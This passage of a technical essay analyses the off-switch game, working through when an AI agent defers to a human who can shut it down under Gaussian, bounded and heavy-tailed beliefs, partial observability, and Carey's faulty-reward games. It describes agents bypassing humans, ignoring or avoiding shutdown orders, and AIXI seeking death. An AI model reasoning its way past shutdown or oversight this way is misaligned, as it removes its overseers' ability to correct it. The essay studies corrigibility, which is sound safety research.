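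In large matters, the human may also have to choose between things she cannot compare, such as a career and a friendship. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look error-prone to the agent, because she may choose differently when the same options come up again. An agent that counts such reversals as mistakes would underestimate how reliable she is.

### A rational human who knows less than the agent

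A human can also decide wrongly without any lapse in reasoning. The original game assumes that she knows U, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In this version, the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. The agent may do best by bypassing the human even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same outcome.

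In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. Only the agent knows which. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
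|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and checking with the human only about modern code. The human keeps the same rule, refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

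The error threshold explains why. Once the agent has seen legacy code, U is 3 or −1 with equal chance, so G = 1.5 and L = 0.5. The human's error rate is then 100%, because her rule blocks the code on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it would fail. This makes Δ −1.5. If the agent has seen modern code, her rule is right every time, and Δ is 2.5. From the agent's point of view, a perfectly rational person can therefore be always right or always wrong, depending on what the agent has seen.

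In this example, the agent can fix the problem by telling her which code it has. She then knows everything relevant and decides correctly in all four cases, which raises the expected payoff from always asking to 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the agent knows, or the agent can tell her everything it has seen, there is an optimal strategy in which the agent always defers. If the agent knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

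Between those extremes, more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the agent asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Expanding a limited message channel can also reduce deference. In some games, adding one message to the set the agent can send changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

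Part of the reason is that a request can carry information. If the agent asks only about modern code, a human who knows its strategy can infer from the request that the code is modern. But the reductions in deference also occur with a human who doesn't make such inferences. Giving this human more information can even lower the expected payoff, which can give the agent a reason to keep her less informed.

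In the model, the agent bypasses the human only when doing so gives her a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, so the strategy with the highest payoff may not be the one she would want. They leave open how often their examples arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the same game but does not make deference depend on what the human and the agent each know. It specifies a small set of utilities for the agent and proves that these are enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the game.

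## Gaussian beliefs

Apart from Theorem 1 and its corollary, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the off-switch game only for Gaussian beliefs, or bell curves. A Gaussian belief has two parameters, its mean m and its standard deviation σ, which together determine the expected loss L.

The formula uses two standard functions. φ(z) is the height at z of the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z, or the probability of a value below z. Write U as m + σz. The action is harmful when z is below −m/σ, and the size of the harm is then −m − σz. The first part contributes −mΦ(−m/σ) to the average. The second contributes σφ(m/σ), because the slope of φ at z is −zφ(z). So

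L = σφ(m/σ) − mΦ(−m/σ),

and G = L + m. The table gives the results for a standard deviation of 1. Its last column is the threshold L/(G + L) for a human who errs equally often at all stakes.

| Mean | Probability of harm | Average size of a harm | Expected loss L | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.399 | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.53 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
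| 2 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.0085 | 1 in 240 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.28 | 0.00038 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.23 | 0.000007 | 1 in 560,000 |

For any other σ, L is its tabulated value at a mean of m/σ, multiplied by σ. Bickel's oil well has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, so m/σ is 0.5. The tabulated L at 0.5 is 0.198, and multiplying it by $20 million gives the $3.96 million reported earlier.

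Each step up in the mean makes harms both rarer and milder. The first step divides L by about 5, and the next three divide it by about 10, 22 and 53. Because these factors grow, the incentive to defer falls faster than exponentially as a Gaussian agent becomes more confident. At a mean of 3, the agent will bypass a human who makes one mistake in 5,000 decisions.

The incentive to defer is also sensitive to σ. L rises with σ at the rate φ(m/σ), which is always positive, so with the mean fixed, a larger variance gives a stronger incentive to defer. Doubling σ at a mean of zero doubles L. At a mean of 3, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises L from 0.00038 to 0.059, about 150 times as much. A small error in an agent's estimate of its own σ can therefore make it badly misjudge whether to ask.

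Decision analysts have used this formula since the 1960s and call it the "unit normal loss integral". *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) extends it to choices among three options and applies it to data from a trial of inhaler treatments with 449 patients. At one common price for a year of healthy life, the Gaussian formula gave a value of perfect information of $1,019, compared with $976 from resampling the trial data, which does not assume a Gaussian.

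The agreement is good because the uncertain quantities were averages over many patients, and the central limit theorem makes such averages roughly Gaussian. Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can give misleading results when the distribution is not Gaussian. An agent proposing one action to one person usually has no such average to rely on.

### Theorem 2 and Stein's lemma

For any belief, Δ is the covariance of U with the human's probability of approval, π(U), minus |m| times the probability that she overrules the agent. Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives the covariance a simpler form when the belief is Gaussian:

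Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × (probability that the human overrules the agent).

Here π′(U) is the slope of the human's policy, meaning how fast her probability of approval rises as the action gets better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the average slope as a loose measure of her rationality. If it is negative, so that on average she is less likely to approve better actions, the agent never defers. (The paper's proof sketch swaps the cases of positive and negative means, but the theorem is correct.)

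The step from the covariance to the slope is Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. Let p(u) be the density of the belief, the height of its curve at u. For a Gaussian, the slope of the density is

p′(u) = −(u − m)p(u)/σ².

The covariance is the integral of (u − m)π(u)p(u). Because (u − m)p(u) equals −σ²p′(u), this is −σ² times the integral of π(u)p′(u). Integration by parts then moves the derivative from p to π and removes the minus sign, which leaves σ² times the average of π′(U).

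A rational human's policy jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so its average slope under the agent's belief is the density of that belief at 0, φ(m/σ)/σ. If the belief has a positive mean, the human overrules the agent with probability Φ(−m/σ). Substituting both values into Theorem 2 gives the formula for L again.

This also shows that Δ isn't always proportional to the σ² in the theorem, because the average slope depends on σ too. When the mean is zero, a wider belief puts less probability near zero, where a rational human's policy changes, so the average slope falls as σ rises. Δ is then about 0.4σ.

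Only a Gaussian allows this step for every policy, because it is the only distribution whose Stein kernel is constant. *Stein-type covariance identities* (Ernst, Reinert and Swan, 2018) explains that for other distributions this kernel, a function of U, replaces σ², and the covariance becomes the average of the product of the kernel and the slope.

Both of Rob's hotel beliefs are uniform, so the kernel at u is half the product of the distances from u to the two ends of the range. At U = 0, where Alice's policy jumps, that is 40 × 60/2 = 1,200 for the original belief and 10 × 90/2 = 450 for the confident one. Multiplying by the density, which is 0.01 in both cases, gives the covariances found earlier, 12 and 4.5. The correct values of Δ are then 8 and 0.5. Theorem 2 would give 4.3 for both beliefs, because it would use the variance, which is 833 for each, instead of the kernel.

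The kernel of a uniform belief shrinks towards the ends of the range. *Stein's density method for multivariate continuous distributions* (2021) gives a formula for the kernel of Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. This kernel grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so the human's judgement of extreme cases matters more than one would estimate from the variance.

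### The logistic human

To model human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the policy

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

This is a logistic curve, also called a soft-max or Boltzmann policy. The human decides at random when U is 0. She decides correctly 73% of the time when the stake is β, 95% of the time when it is 3β, and more than 99% of the time when it is 5β.

Three plots show Δ against σ and β for a negative, a zero and a positive mean, with a black line where Δ is zero. At a mean of zero, the agent defers for every combination of σ and β. At the other two means, it stops deferring once σ is low enough and β is high enough. The example of the toddler in the self-driving car belongs in that corner of the positive-mean plot, where the agent acts without asking.

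Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact position of the line. The agent does at least as well by deferring if and only if

|m| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Their proof shifts the bell curve sideways until the two halves of an integral cancel. Comparing the human's reliability with the agent's own gives the same answer. Suppose the mean is positive and the agent somehow learned the size of U, x, but not its sign. Acting would then be a mistake with probability

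1/(1 + exp(2mx/σ²)),

because that is the chance that a Gaussian value of size x is negative. The human makes a mistake with probability 1/(1 + exp(x/β)). The two expressions have the same form, so if 1/β is larger than 2m/σ², the human is more reliable than the agent at every stake. If it is smaller, she is less reliable at every stake.

With σ = 1 and a mean of 3, the agent defers if β is at most 1/6. At β = 1/6, the human's overall error rate equals the probability of harm, about 1 in 740. If she instead erred equally often at all stakes, she could make only a tenth as many mistakes before the agent bypassed her. The difference comes entirely from the soft-max model's assumption that people rarely get important decisions wrong. Wängberg and colleagues consider that model no more realistic than the Gaussian belief.

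Under this rule, halving every possible value of U can lead an agent that would have asked the human to act alone, because the mean halves but the variance is divided by four. The agent has less reason to ask because a logistic human is less reliable when less is at stake, while its own confidence in the sign of U hasn't changed.

Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which two agents each control an advertising campaign and a marketing manager with β = 1 can stop either. Each agent's belief about its own campaign has a mean of 0.48, just below the limit of 0.5, and a standard deviation of 1. If one agent were switched off, the other would ask the manager, since asking is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48.

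Each agent also expects the other's campaign to lose money, with a mean of −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60. Once the second agent launches, the first agent's choice affects only 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Its belief about that quantity has a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32, which puts the limit at 0.16, so it launches without asking. The second agent reasons the same way, and the game's only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking.

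### The cost of overstating uncertainty

If a larger σ makes an agent defer more, a designer might program the agent to be less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated product. The designer knows the Gaussian distribution of U across customers, and each customer gives the agent a noisy signal of her own U. The designer can make the agent more uncertain by telling it that the signal is noisier than it is.

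The agent's incentive to defer rose steadily with σ. The agent produced the most value for the customer when σ matched that of the true posterior, the belief it would reach by updating correctly on the signal, and less when σ was higher or lower. The paper concludes that overconfident agents are hard to correct and underconfident ones are ineffective.

Inflating an agent's uncertainty loses value partly because the agent then asks a fallible human too often. Suppose the human is logistic with β = 1 and the agent's accurate belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 1. The mean is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent should act, which is worth 1. If its designer inflates σ to 1.5, the limit rises to 1.125 and the agent asks instead. Under the accurate belief, asking is worth only about 0.87.

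An underconfident agent is also worse at deciding what to propose, and the human can only veto a bad proposal, not replace it with a better one. In the experiment, the loss in value was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from. Suppose the values of the possible actions are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a rational human can veto any proposal. An agent that ignores all its evidence proposes an action at random, which is worth 0.40 on average however many actions there are. An agent that knows the values and proposes the best action averages 0.40 with one action, 0.68 with two and 1.54 with ten.

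This makes it difficult to use uncertainty as a safety measure, because useful systems choose among a huge number of actions. The problem is less serious if a designer can make the agent choose its proposal using an accurate belief and use an inflated σ only to decide whether to ask. The agent would then lose value only by asking too often, and it would lose nothing if the human is rational and asking has no downside. But the off-switch game was attractive because the agent deferred when its own beliefs implied that deferring was best, and this agent no longer defers for that reason.

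### Learning a Gaussian belief from choices

The original game takes the agent's belief as given, but in the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the agent has to learn it. In a signalling game, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Here the human is the sender, the agent is the receiver, and the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. If the agent then defers, the human also makes the final decision.

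Their example is a risotto in which only the amount of butter varies. The human says she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The agent starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which here are the possible curves relating butter to taste. The heights of the curve at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The agent updates on the human's choices and then compares a new recipe with her best existing one, which stands in for shutdown.

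U is the difference in taste between the two recipes. A difference between jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian, with

m = (mean of the new recipe) − (mean of the old one),

σ² = (variance of the new) + (variance of the old) − 2 × (their covariance).

Because of the covariance term, an agent can be very unsure how good two recipes are and still be sure which is better. If the recipes are nearly identical, their tastes rise and fall together across the plausible curves, so σ is small and the agent has little reason to ask.

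The human in this version compares the two recipes with Gaussian noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, and let D = √(σ² + s²). For a positive mean, the payoffs that Benavoli and colleagues derive simplify to

Δ = (σ²/D)φ(m/D) − mΦ(−m/D).

When s = 0, this is the formula for L. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the agent defers as long as s is below about 0.88.

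The conditions for deferring described earlier follow from the same payoffs. An agent never loses by asking a rational human, and an agent that is certain never defers to a noisy one. If the human is noisy and the agent is uncertain, whether it defers depends on m, σ and s. If sending messages lowers the agent's payoff, an agent that is certain bypasses even a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise communication with the agent.

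However, choices between pairs reveal which recipe the human prefers but not by how much. The paper notes that they determine her utility only up to an order-preserving transformation. Because Δ depends on how strong her preferences are, the agent has to get the sizes of G and L partly from its prior and its assumptions about the noise in her choices. Two agents that predict her choices equally well could therefore differ on whether to ask her.

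The true posterior is not Gaussian either. Updating a Gaussian process on choices produces a skewed distribution, which the paper approximates with a Gaussian to get its formulas. In the 1,000 simulated games described earlier, two of the methods used Gaussian approximations and one sampled from the skewed posterior, and their decisions differed little. This gives some reassurance that mild skewness does not matter much. But the simulation drew the human's utilities from a Gaussian process, so it could not show what happens when the agent has wrongly ruled out extreme values.

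### Which results need the bell curve

Some of these results hold for beliefs of any shape. An agent has a strict incentive to defer to the human only if her approvals have a positive covariance with U. Acting on an inaccurate belief can never raise expected value, as calculated under the accurate belief, because the accurate belief already leads the agent to the best available choice.

The ranking by variance is much less robust, because non-Gaussian beliefs can differ in shape as well as spread. The incentive falls very fast because the Gaussian has thin tails. At a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the two-valued belief that maximises the expected loss gives L = 0.081, more than 200 times the Gaussian figure.

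A small departure from a Gaussian can greatly change the expected loss. Suppose an agent's belief is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the action causes a harm of 10. The expected loss is about 0.0104. The overall mean and standard deviation change only slightly, to 2.99 and 1.08, but a Gaussian with those values has an expected loss of only 0.0009. An agent that used only the mean and variance and assumed a Gaussian would underestimate its reason to ask by a factor of eleven.

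## Bounded beliefs and harms given no probability

A Gaussian belief gives some probability to harms of every size, however confident the agent is. A bounded belief has a lowest possible value, and if that value is above zero, the expected loss L is exactly 0. The incentive to defer to a rational human is then also 0, because the agent is certain that she will say yes.

When L = 0, any drawback to asking makes the agent prefer to act alone. If the human errs at rate ε, all her mistakes are refusals of something good, so Δ = −εm, where m is the mean of the agent's belief. If she never errs but asking her lowers the reward by c, for instance by taking up her time, then Δ = −c.

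Such an agent can still be very uncertain. It might believe that U is anywhere between 1 and 1,000. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that is unsure which colour of paperclip people like but sure that they want paperclips.

### The uniform belief

Suppose U is equally likely to be anywhere between m − h and m + h. The standard deviation is h/√3. If the range includes zero, the probability of harm is (h − m)/2h and the average harm is (h − m)/2, so

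L = (h − m)²/4h.

A standard deviation of 1 means that h is √3, or about 1.73. The table compares this belief with a Gaussian of the same mean and standard deviation.

| Mean | Range of U | Probability of harm | Expected loss L | L for a Gaussian | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 to 1.73 | 50% | 0.433 | 0.399 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.73 to 2.73 | 21% | 0.077 | 0.083 | 6.7% |
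| 3 | 1.27 to 4.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.00038 | none |

The two shapes give similar results until the lower end of the uniform range reaches zero, at a mean of 1.73. There the uniform L is 0 and the Gaussian L is 0.017. Beyond that mean, extra variance doesn't change the uniform L until the range extends below zero again. At a mean of 3, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.7 almost triples the variance but leaves L at 0. Raising it to 2 extends the range down to −0.46, and L becomes 0.016.

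### Where shutdown sits on the scale

"Bounded" can describe an action's true value, the reward scale a designer sets, or the agent's belief about one action. L depends only on the belief. On a scale from −100 to 100, a belief that U lies between 20 and 60 gives L = 0, even if the true value is −80.

A reward scale can still force L to be 0, depending on shutdown's score. Suppose Rob scores hotels from 0 to 1 and considers every score equally likely. If shutdown scores s, then U is the hotel's score minus s, so L = s²/2 and G = (1 − s)²/2.

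| Score of shutdown | Expected gain G | Expected loss L | Highest error rate at which Rob defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

The rows for 0.4 and 0.1 are Rob's original and confident beliefs about the hotel, with the values divided by 100. The two beliefs differ only in where the value of shutdown falls within their range.

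A designer might give shutdown a score of 0, the bottom of the scale, because a machine that is off earns no reward. No score can then represent an action worse than shutdown, so L is 0 for every action, however well the agent learns the scores. Widening the scale to 0–10 wouldn't help. The designer has to move shutdown up the scale, and reward models trained on comparisons between outputs don't show where to put it.

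Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar sensitivity in AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that can learn any computable environment. In AIXI's world model, the probabilities of all possible next observations can sum to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The agent receives no reward after death, so death is worth exactly 0 on any reward scale.

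A version of this agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all other rewards are positive and seeks death if they are all negative. In standard models, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but it does here, because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values shift.

Neither version would have a reason to consult a human. With only positive rewards, L is 0, so the agent acts, and with only negative rewards, G is 0, so it switches itself off. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

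Scoring shutdown only slightly above the bottom of the scale causes a milder problem. If shutdown scores 0.1, no harm can count as more than 0.1 worse than shutdown, so a disappointing room and a fatal fire may count the same. Suppose a hotel is otherwise worth 0.5 more than shutdown and the human errs 1% of the time. Rob would then ask only if the probability of harm was above about 5%, even if the harm was a fatal fire.

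### Carey's faulty reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work, and Carey (2017) took up the question in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an agent works for a human whose reward function only she fully knows. In Carey's version, the human gives an order at each step and the system decides whether to follow it. The system assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

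The reward depends on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the human knows. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. But in 10% of cases the programmer has made a sign error, and the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, so either 2 or 54. The system has the right probabilities for θ but assigns no probability to its reward function being wrong.

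With shutdown worth 0, the risky action has G = 1 and L = 25 under the correct reward function, and G = 28 and L = 0 under the faulty one. The standard deviation is 26 in both cases, so the sign error removes the expected loss without reducing the system's uncertainty.

For each game, Carey asks whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected payoff. The first game has no off switch. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it expects at least 2 from that action and only 1 from the safe one. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1, the risky action actually yields −50, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases can't make up the loss.

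In the second game, she can order a shutdown after the system has started on the risky course but before the harm occurs. The faulty system ignores the order. According to its reward function, continuing is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, so a human choosing well would never order a shutdown. The system therefore concludes that the order is one of her rare random choices. Those are equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so its belief about θ stays at 50/50.

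In the remaining games, the programmer hard-codes the system to obey any shutdown order it receives.

| Additional feature | What the faulty system does when θ = 1 | Can the human expect a positive payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the risky course and is shut down | Yes, 0.9 |
| It can avoid the point where she can order a shutdown | Avoids it and causes the harm | No |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | No, 0 |
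| It gets as much for shutting down as it expects from continuing, and avoiding the order costs it a little | Allows the shutdown | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same reward, but avoiding the order gains it a little | Avoids it and causes the harm | No |

She gets the 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. A working system takes the safe action, worth 1, and a faulty one is switched off, worth 0. The large reward for shutting down fails because a working system also shuts down to collect it, so it does nothing useful.

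The last two games use a simple form of utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. Whether it works depends on a trivial advantage or disadvantage, such as whether the system could reuse the switch's hardware. A stricter version would make the system exactly indifferent to shutdown, but then its choice would often be undefined. Breaking every tie in the human's favour would make the system defer whenever shutdown was possible, which Carey says defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

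The payoffs in these games depend on the numbers that Carey chose. If a sign error had a probability below about 6%, the human's expected payoff would be positive even in the first game. But the faulty system would ignore a shutdown order no matter how rare such errors were.

In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum post on the same problem, one contributor replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but it's a weak defence of an off switch because, as Carey argues, an off switch is there for when everything else has failed.

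### A small verified module

Carey proposes a shutdown module small and simple enough for its designers to verify rigorously. It would watch for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. All this should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of available actions is wrong.

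*New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which funded Carey's work, also argues that a system that learns its utility function still needs additional safeguards.

Carey's games show how hard this is. Verified code can make the system obey an order it receives, but can't stop it from avoiding the order. The incentives to avoid it come from the unverified part of the system, and Carey's attempts to cancel them with extra rewards all failed or depended on luck. Carey thinks the CIRL framework could describe a system that meets the requirements, but leaves its design as an open problem.

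Later proofs make other strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. For example, the agent must know everything the human observes, and the human must never request a shutdown when continuing would be better.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that maximising a single reward cannot guarantee corrigibility. The proof covers agents that can shut down, which earns 0 from then on, or tamper with their reward to receive more than twice the normal maximum forever. The paper instead proposes a small set of utilities, including separate ones for safety that take strict priority over the task, but designers still have to write them correctly.

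### Leaving some probability on every serious harm

Designers could also make sure that the agent never rules out a serious harm. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the principle that only logical truths and falsehoods should have a probability of 1 or 0. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is its earlier probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

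Carey's faulty system would need only a little doubt about its reward function to obey the human. Let w be the probability it gives to that function having the wrong sign. The −50 outcome then has probability w/2, so L = 25w and G = 28 − 27w. The human chooses wrongly between continuing and shutdown at most 0.5% of the time, because half of her random choices are right by chance. At that error rate, the system obeys her if w is above about 0.56%, or 1 in 180.

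At that threshold, a shutdown order raises the probability of the −50 outcome from about 0.3% to 36%, just enough to bring the expected value of continuing down to zero. If the system instead gave sign errors their true probability of 10%, it would defer to a human who erred up to 9% of the time.

Cromwell's rule makes L positive, but L changes the decision only if it exceeds what the agent loses by asking plus what it expects to lose from the human's mistakes. Suppose the agent has the uniform belief with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, plus a small probability of a serious harm. If the human errs 1% of the time regardless of the stakes and asking has no other downside, L has to be above about 0.03. A harm of 10 then changes the decision only if its probability is above about 1 in 330, and a harm of 1,000 only if its probability is above about 1 in 33,000.

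Lindley suggested leaving perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples could change your mind. In the example above, a harm with that probability would make the agent ask only if the harm was about 10,000 times as large as the action's average benefit. So a probability large enough to let an agent learn from a disaster may be much too small to make the agent ask beforehand.

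A small probability may also shrink with experience. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero even in a dangerous environment, because it can never learn from its own death. The same could happen with any harm severe enough to stop an agent from learning.

The designers must also ensure that the agent can represent the harm at all. Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations that leave things out. One of Carey's examples concerns a safeguard that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The system obeys the human for a while, checks how well its model predicts her orders, and defers permanently if the model does badly.

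Suppose the system cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. Whenever the human orders the good action, the system records that it predicted her order correctly, so it passes the check and keeps doing the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the system never shuts down. A learned model of her preferences could similarly lack the feature that makes an action harmful. One commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* lists the usual remedies, including giving the agent many different models or models that can grow with the data. These make such gaps less likely, but a designer can't easily confirm that none remain.

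If an agent assigned every action a substantial probability of serious harm, it would ask about everything. The same post describes a household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up a mug or touches a couch cushion, and calls it practically useless. To get deference only where it matters, designers have to assign a higher probability of harm to some actions than to others, so they need some idea in advance of which actions could be dangerous.

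## Heavy-tailed beliefs

A heavy-tailed belief gives extreme values more probability than any exponential curve would. Formally, the upper tail is heavy if exp(tx) × P(U > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive number t. The lower tail is heavy if the same is true of −U. Gaussian and bounded beliefs are not heavy-tailed. The standard example is a power law, under which an outcome ten times as extreme is always less likely by roughly the same factor, such as 1,000.

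### How an agent acquires heavy tails

An agent's beliefs can become heavy-tailed even if everything it observes is Gaussian and its designers never mention extremes. Weitzman (2009) based an argument about climate policy on this fact in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

Suppose the values of some type of action follow a Gaussian with a known mean m but an unknown standard deviation s. The agent has observed n of these values, and v is their average squared distance from m. Before seeing them, it gave each possible s a weight proportional to 1/sᵏ, where k = 1 is the usual choice for someone with no idea of the scale. To predict the next value u, the agent averages over all the bell curves that s allows, weighting each by how well it fits the data. The result is

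p(u) ∝ (1 + (u − m)²/(nv))^(−(n + k)/2).

This is Student's t-distribution with n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, and far from the mean its tail probability is proportional to the distance raised to the power −(n + k − 1). (Weitzman counts the degrees of freedom as n + k, one more than the usual convention.) The average includes some curves that are much wider than the data suggest, and these supply nearly all of the probability far from the mean. More data make such curves less plausible but never rule them out, because a small sample would probably contain no extreme values even if s were large.

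### Three degrees of freedom

With k = 1, an agent that has seen three values has a Student-t belief with three degrees of freedom. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its density at a distance x from the mean is 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Integrating the harms gives, for a mean m above zero,

L = (1 − m·arctan(1/m))/π,

with arctan in radians. At a mean of zero, L is 1/π.

| Mean | Probability of harm | Average size of a harm | Expected loss L | L for a Gaussian | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
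|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.318 | 0.399 | 50% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.75 | 0.068 | 0.083 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.14 | 0.0231 | 0.0085 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.69% | 1.60 | 0.0111 | 0.00038 | 1 in 270 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 2.07 | 0.0064 | 0.000007 | 1 in 630 |

The heavy-tailed agent has less reason to ask than the Gaussian agent when the mean is zero, but more when the mean is above about 1.27. At a mean of 3, it has about 29 times as much reason to ask as the Gaussian agent.

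Both beliefs have a variance of 1, but much of the Student-t's variance comes from rare extremes, because variance squares distances from the mean. The rest of the belief must therefore lie closer to the mean, and 82% of the total probability is within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for the Gaussian. When the mean is zero, Δ is half the average distance from the mean. That average distance is 0.64 for the Student-t and 0.80 for the Gaussian. When the mean is 3, only outcomes more than three standard deviations below it are harmful, and the Student-t gives these about five times as much probability as the Gaussian does.

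As a Gaussian agent grows more confident, it expects harms to be both rarer and milder, but under the Student-t they become rarer and more severe. For large means, L is close to 1/(3πm²), so doubling the mean only divides L by about four.

More data bring the belief closer to a Gaussian, but the tails converge slowly. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, L is about 0.0020 after ten observations and 0.00075 after thirty, still twice the Gaussian value.

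An agent could avoid the averaging by treating the spread in its data as the true standard deviation. The three observed values behind the belief in the table have a spread of only 0.58. A Gaussian with that standard deviation and a mean of 3 has an expected loss of about 0.00000001, a millionth of the correct figure. The agent would then bypass almost any human, solely because it ignored its uncertainty about s.

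### Rare extremes on one side

A belief can also have a heavy tail on only one side, as when an action might do enormous good but only limited harm, or the reverse. Neither case stops the agent from deferring to a rational human. But if she errs at a fixed rate ε, her mistakes reduce Δ by ε(G + L), so a large enough tail on either side makes Δ negative.

Under Rob's original belief about the hotel, G = 18 and L = 8. If Alice errs 5% of the time, Δ is 6.7, so Rob asks her. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome worth 1,000,000 raises G to about 1,018 and leaves L near 8, so Rob will tolerate an error rate of only 0.8%. Rob then books without asking, because a mistaken refusal could lose the huge benefit. If the extreme outcome is instead worth −1,000,000, L rises to about 1,008 and the tolerable error rate is 1.8%. Rob then switches itself off, because Alice might approve the booking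 by mistake.

A smaller harm would have increased deference. At the same probability, a harm of 10,000 raises L to about 18, level with G, and Δ from 6.7 to 16.2. Above 10,000, Rob favours switching itself off, and a larger harm only increases the expected loss from Alice's mistakes.

The table shows how much depends on Alice's error rate in the extreme case. In every row, she errs 5% of the time at ordinary stakes.

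| Alice's error rate in the extreme case | With the rare benefit | With the rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Books without asking (Δ = −43) | Switches itself off (Δ = −33) |
| 0% | Asks (Δ = 6.7) | Asks (Δ = 16.7) |
| 50% | Books without asking (Δ = −493) | Switches itself off (Δ = −483) |

If Alice never misjudges the extreme case, the rare benefit has no effect on Δ and the rare harm makes Rob more deferential. The result is similar for the logistic human of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, because the expected loss from her mistakes is at most 0.28β however extreme the outcomes. Alice can be less reliable than this and still keep the expected loss finite. If the probability of outcomes beyond a size x falls as x^−a and her error rate falls as x^−b, the expected loss is finite whenever a + b > 1.

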